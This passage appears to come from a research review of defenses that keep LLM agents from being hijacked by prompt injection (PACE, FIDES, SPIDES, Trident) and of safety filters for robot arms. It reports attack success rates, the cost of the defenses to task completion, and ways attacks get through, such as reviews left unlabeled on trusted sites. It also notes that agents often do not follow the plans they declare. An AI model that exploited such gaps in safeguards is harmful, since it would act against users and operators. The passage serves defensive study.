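PACE is less strict than FIDES, and some attacks succeed. On AgentDojo, the most effective type of attack succeeded 8.1% of the time against gpt-5.6-luna with PACE, compared with 100% without protection.

Another experiment makes the three-point figure less certain. To measure what each part of PACE contributes, Li and colleagues ran Qwen on a subset of the cases. On 60 AgentDyn tasks, the complete system cut the completion rate from 66.7% to 33.3%. They acknowledge that the three-point limit doesn't hold for this subset, whose mix of tasks differs from the full benchmark's.

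When only the check for untrusted influence was active in the same experiment, the agent completed 13.6% of the AgentDojo tasks, down from 76.8%, and none of the AgentDyn tasks. It regained most of its performance under the more permissive design, which lets the other check overrule this one. However, the formal guarantee that untrusted data cannot reach a risky action covers only a stricter version of PACE, which does not allow overruling and was not tested.

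Results for competing designs also depend on who tests them. In the PACE tests, FIDES completed between 0% and 60% of the tasks on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reports that FIDES performs about as well on WASP as PRUDENTIA, which completed between 50% and 85%. The two teams used different models and adapted FIDES to the benchmark differently. AGENTCAP's designers also measured its losses of two to seven points themselves, so ranking these systems by their published losses would mean little.

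### Who writes the policies

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares several defenses and finds that fixed rules reduce useful work mainly because the policies are incomplete. If the shop's policy doesn't mention gift cards, the agent can't refund one, even when the customer is clearly owed a refund. Sending every case the policy doesn't cover to a person is a poor remedy because it causes approval fatigue.

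Missing labels can also lead an agent to trust text it shouldn't. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the methods of FIDES to web browsers. A page in an online shop may contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's card number, and only the site's owner knows which is which. Users therefore list the sites they trust, and the owners of those sites label the parts of each page. Unlabeled content on a trusted site counts as trusted and public. If an owner forgets to label the reviews, agents can still work, but they will read an attacker's review as if the shop had written it.

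With correct labels, SPIDES completed between 67% and 86% of 56 ordinary tasks, depending on the model. It also blocked every attack, even though the testers let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. But Zverev and colleagues ran these tests on 28 websites that they had built and labeled. On the open web, thousands of companies would have to label their sites, mostly for the benefit of other people's agents.

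A language model can do part of the policy writing. In *Trident* (2026), an administrator writes a general policy once, including templates such as "one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file". For each task, a model that never sees untrusted data selects the templates the task needs and may make them stricter. It can't loosen them or write new ones, so its mistakes may block useful work but can't permit anything the administrator didn't allow.

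### Restrictions that raise the completion rate

Limiting a planner's freedom can also help it finish. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents a plan as text and let them carry it out one step at a time. On three of four benchmarks, agents followed the plan's order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model, and did so least often when plans were long.

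The team then built four programs that control execution, each for a different kind of plan:

- A fixed plan, which the agent follows without changes.
- A plan that the agent revises after each step.
- A plan divided into smaller goals, which separate workers carry out.
- A search, in which the agent tries several plans and another model picks the best result.

The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs. ALFWorld has 134 simulated household tasks, SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, and the WebArena test has 204 tasks on websites.

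| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 38% | 46% |
| Plan given as text | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| Enforced: fixed plan | 56% | 37% | 37% |
| Enforced: smaller goals | 84% | 44% | 54% |
| Enforced: search | 92% | 40% | 58% |

Matching the executor to the plan raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. An agent without any plan already solved 38% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, so the matched executor beat it by only 6 percentage points. On Mind2Web, the best method did no better than having no plan.

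The 92% also benefits from repeated attempts, which many agents can't make. Search tried about three plans per task on ALFWorld, each from a fresh copy of the environment. The refund shop can't try three different payments to a customer and keep the best result. Three attempts without a plan, judged in the same way, still did worse than search, so repeated attempts explain only part of the gain. The 84% for smaller goals is a better guide for work that an agent can't repeat.

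Both headline gains also come from the best method for each benchmark, which Oota and colleagues identified from the results. When the model chose the method itself, it reached 72% on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench Verified. The results gave no evidence that it could match methods to individual tasks better than chance.

The study shows that an agent can give up control over the order of its steps without becoming less capable. The exception was a fixed plan, which scored about eight points lower than no plan on WebArena (37.2% against 45.5%), where an agent often has to see a page before it can choose its next step. The study doesn't show that safety restrictions can be added without lowering performance, because none of the programs it tested checks whether an action is safe.

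### Robots steered into unfamiliar positions

Restrictions reduce robots' performance in a different way. When a safety filter changes a movement, the arm ends up somewhere unexpected, and the network that controls it may be unable to continue. Hu and colleagues noticed this when AEGIS lifted an arm higher than in almost any of its training examples. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on a physical robot arm and presents a method, InteR-VLA, that reduces it.

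The arm had two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. The team used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and trained each on 50 basic demonstrations per task plus 150 more of one of three kinds:

- *Direct* demonstrations take the shortest path, with obstacles nearby but never in the way.
- *Varied* demonstrations reach the goal by different routes, such as a curve or a path to one side, with no obstacles present.
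- *Avoidance* demonstrations go over or around an obstacle that blocks the path.

The filter worked like AEGIS. Each figure below is the share of 20 runs in which the robot finished the task.

| Additional demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Direct, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
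| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

With direct demonstrations, adding the filter cut π0.5's successes from six runs to one on the sponge task and from nine to one on the drawer task. But without the filter, the robot hit the obstacle in every run, including the successful ones. If a collision counts as failure, the unfiltered robot never succeeded, and the filter raised its success rate slightly. Comparing FIDES with an agent that has unlimited approvals raises the same problem, because the apparent loss in performance depends on what the unrestricted system can do without being marked as failing.

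Varied demonstrations recovered most of the lost performance without increasing the amount of training data. Huang and colleagues explain this with a measure of how much the situations in the training data differ from those the robot meets when the filter is active. Zero means that they match. Suppose the basic demonstrations differ by 0.8 and the varied ones by 0.4. With 50 of the first and 150 of the second, the difference for the combined data is at most

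0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5

The combined data is therefore a better match than the basic demonstrations if the varied demonstrations are closer to what the robot will meet. Nobody can measure that in advance, because it depends on the robot, the filter and the surroundings, but the experiments suggest that it often holds. Both kinds of training also beat direct demonstrations when the obstacles were larger, of a new type or in new places.

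π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after varied training and 65% after avoidance training. With new obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. None of the 240 filtered runs in the table ended in a collision, so the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 1.2% for runs like these. AEGIS did far worse in Hu and colleagues' simulations, where the scenes were more varied.

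People still had to guide the robot through 150 more demonstrations for each task, so InteR-VLA shifts part of the filter's burden to training. But better training can't remove all of the burden. For example, a Simplex car that allows for wet roads will brake too early on dry ones, no matter how good its main controller is.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The restrictions reduce software agents' performance most on data-dependent tasks, especially those that end in a consequential action. In one of the Microsoft tests, PRUDENTIA opened untrusted text to summarize a day's appointments and find a password-reset link, but it needed no approval because it only reported the results to the user.

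The restrictions reduce performance very little on tasks that don't depend on untrusted text. The ordinary tasks on WASP were to post a comment or upvote a post, and the planner could do either without reading what strangers had written. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals for these tasks, while the basic agent needed between one and four per task on average. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model, because the planted instructions never reached its planner and so couldn't interfere with its work.

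*Trident* attributes the performance loss on the other tasks to replanning. In an ordinary program, a decision based on untrusted data affects only a limited section of code. An agent that replans after every observation has no such section, so everything it does after reading untrusted data is also labeled untrusted.

Trident's planner therefore never reads untrusted text. It receives only restricted answers, much like those FIDES allows, and the system caps the total number of bits that can reach it. With a six-bit cap, an attacker who controls the text can choose among at most 2⁶ = 64 courses of action, all of which must comply with the administrator's policy. On 45 tasks designed to require reading untrusted data, Trident completed only 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model, though it did better on average than CaMeL, Progent or FIDES.

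How much the restrictions reduce performance also depends on how much of the decision the user leaves to the text the agent reads. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing open. A request to handle a caterer's email about a particular event leaves the details open but limits who may receive money and for what. If the user says "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can reliably distinguish the user's wishes from an attacker's, so the agent has to ask or refuse.

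An operator can sometimes reduce the performance lost to restrictions by taking the deciding facts from a trusted source. In Trident's example, the caterer's email can influence which vendor gets paid, but the account number comes from the company's own records. The email is the only source for the amount, so the policy can only cap it. The refund shop's order records contain the price and the payment method, and the courier's records show whether the parcel arrived, so the complaint only has to identify the order. If the owner instead told the agent to keep customers happy, the right response might be an apology, a discount or a replacement, and the agent would have to choose based on the customer's own words.
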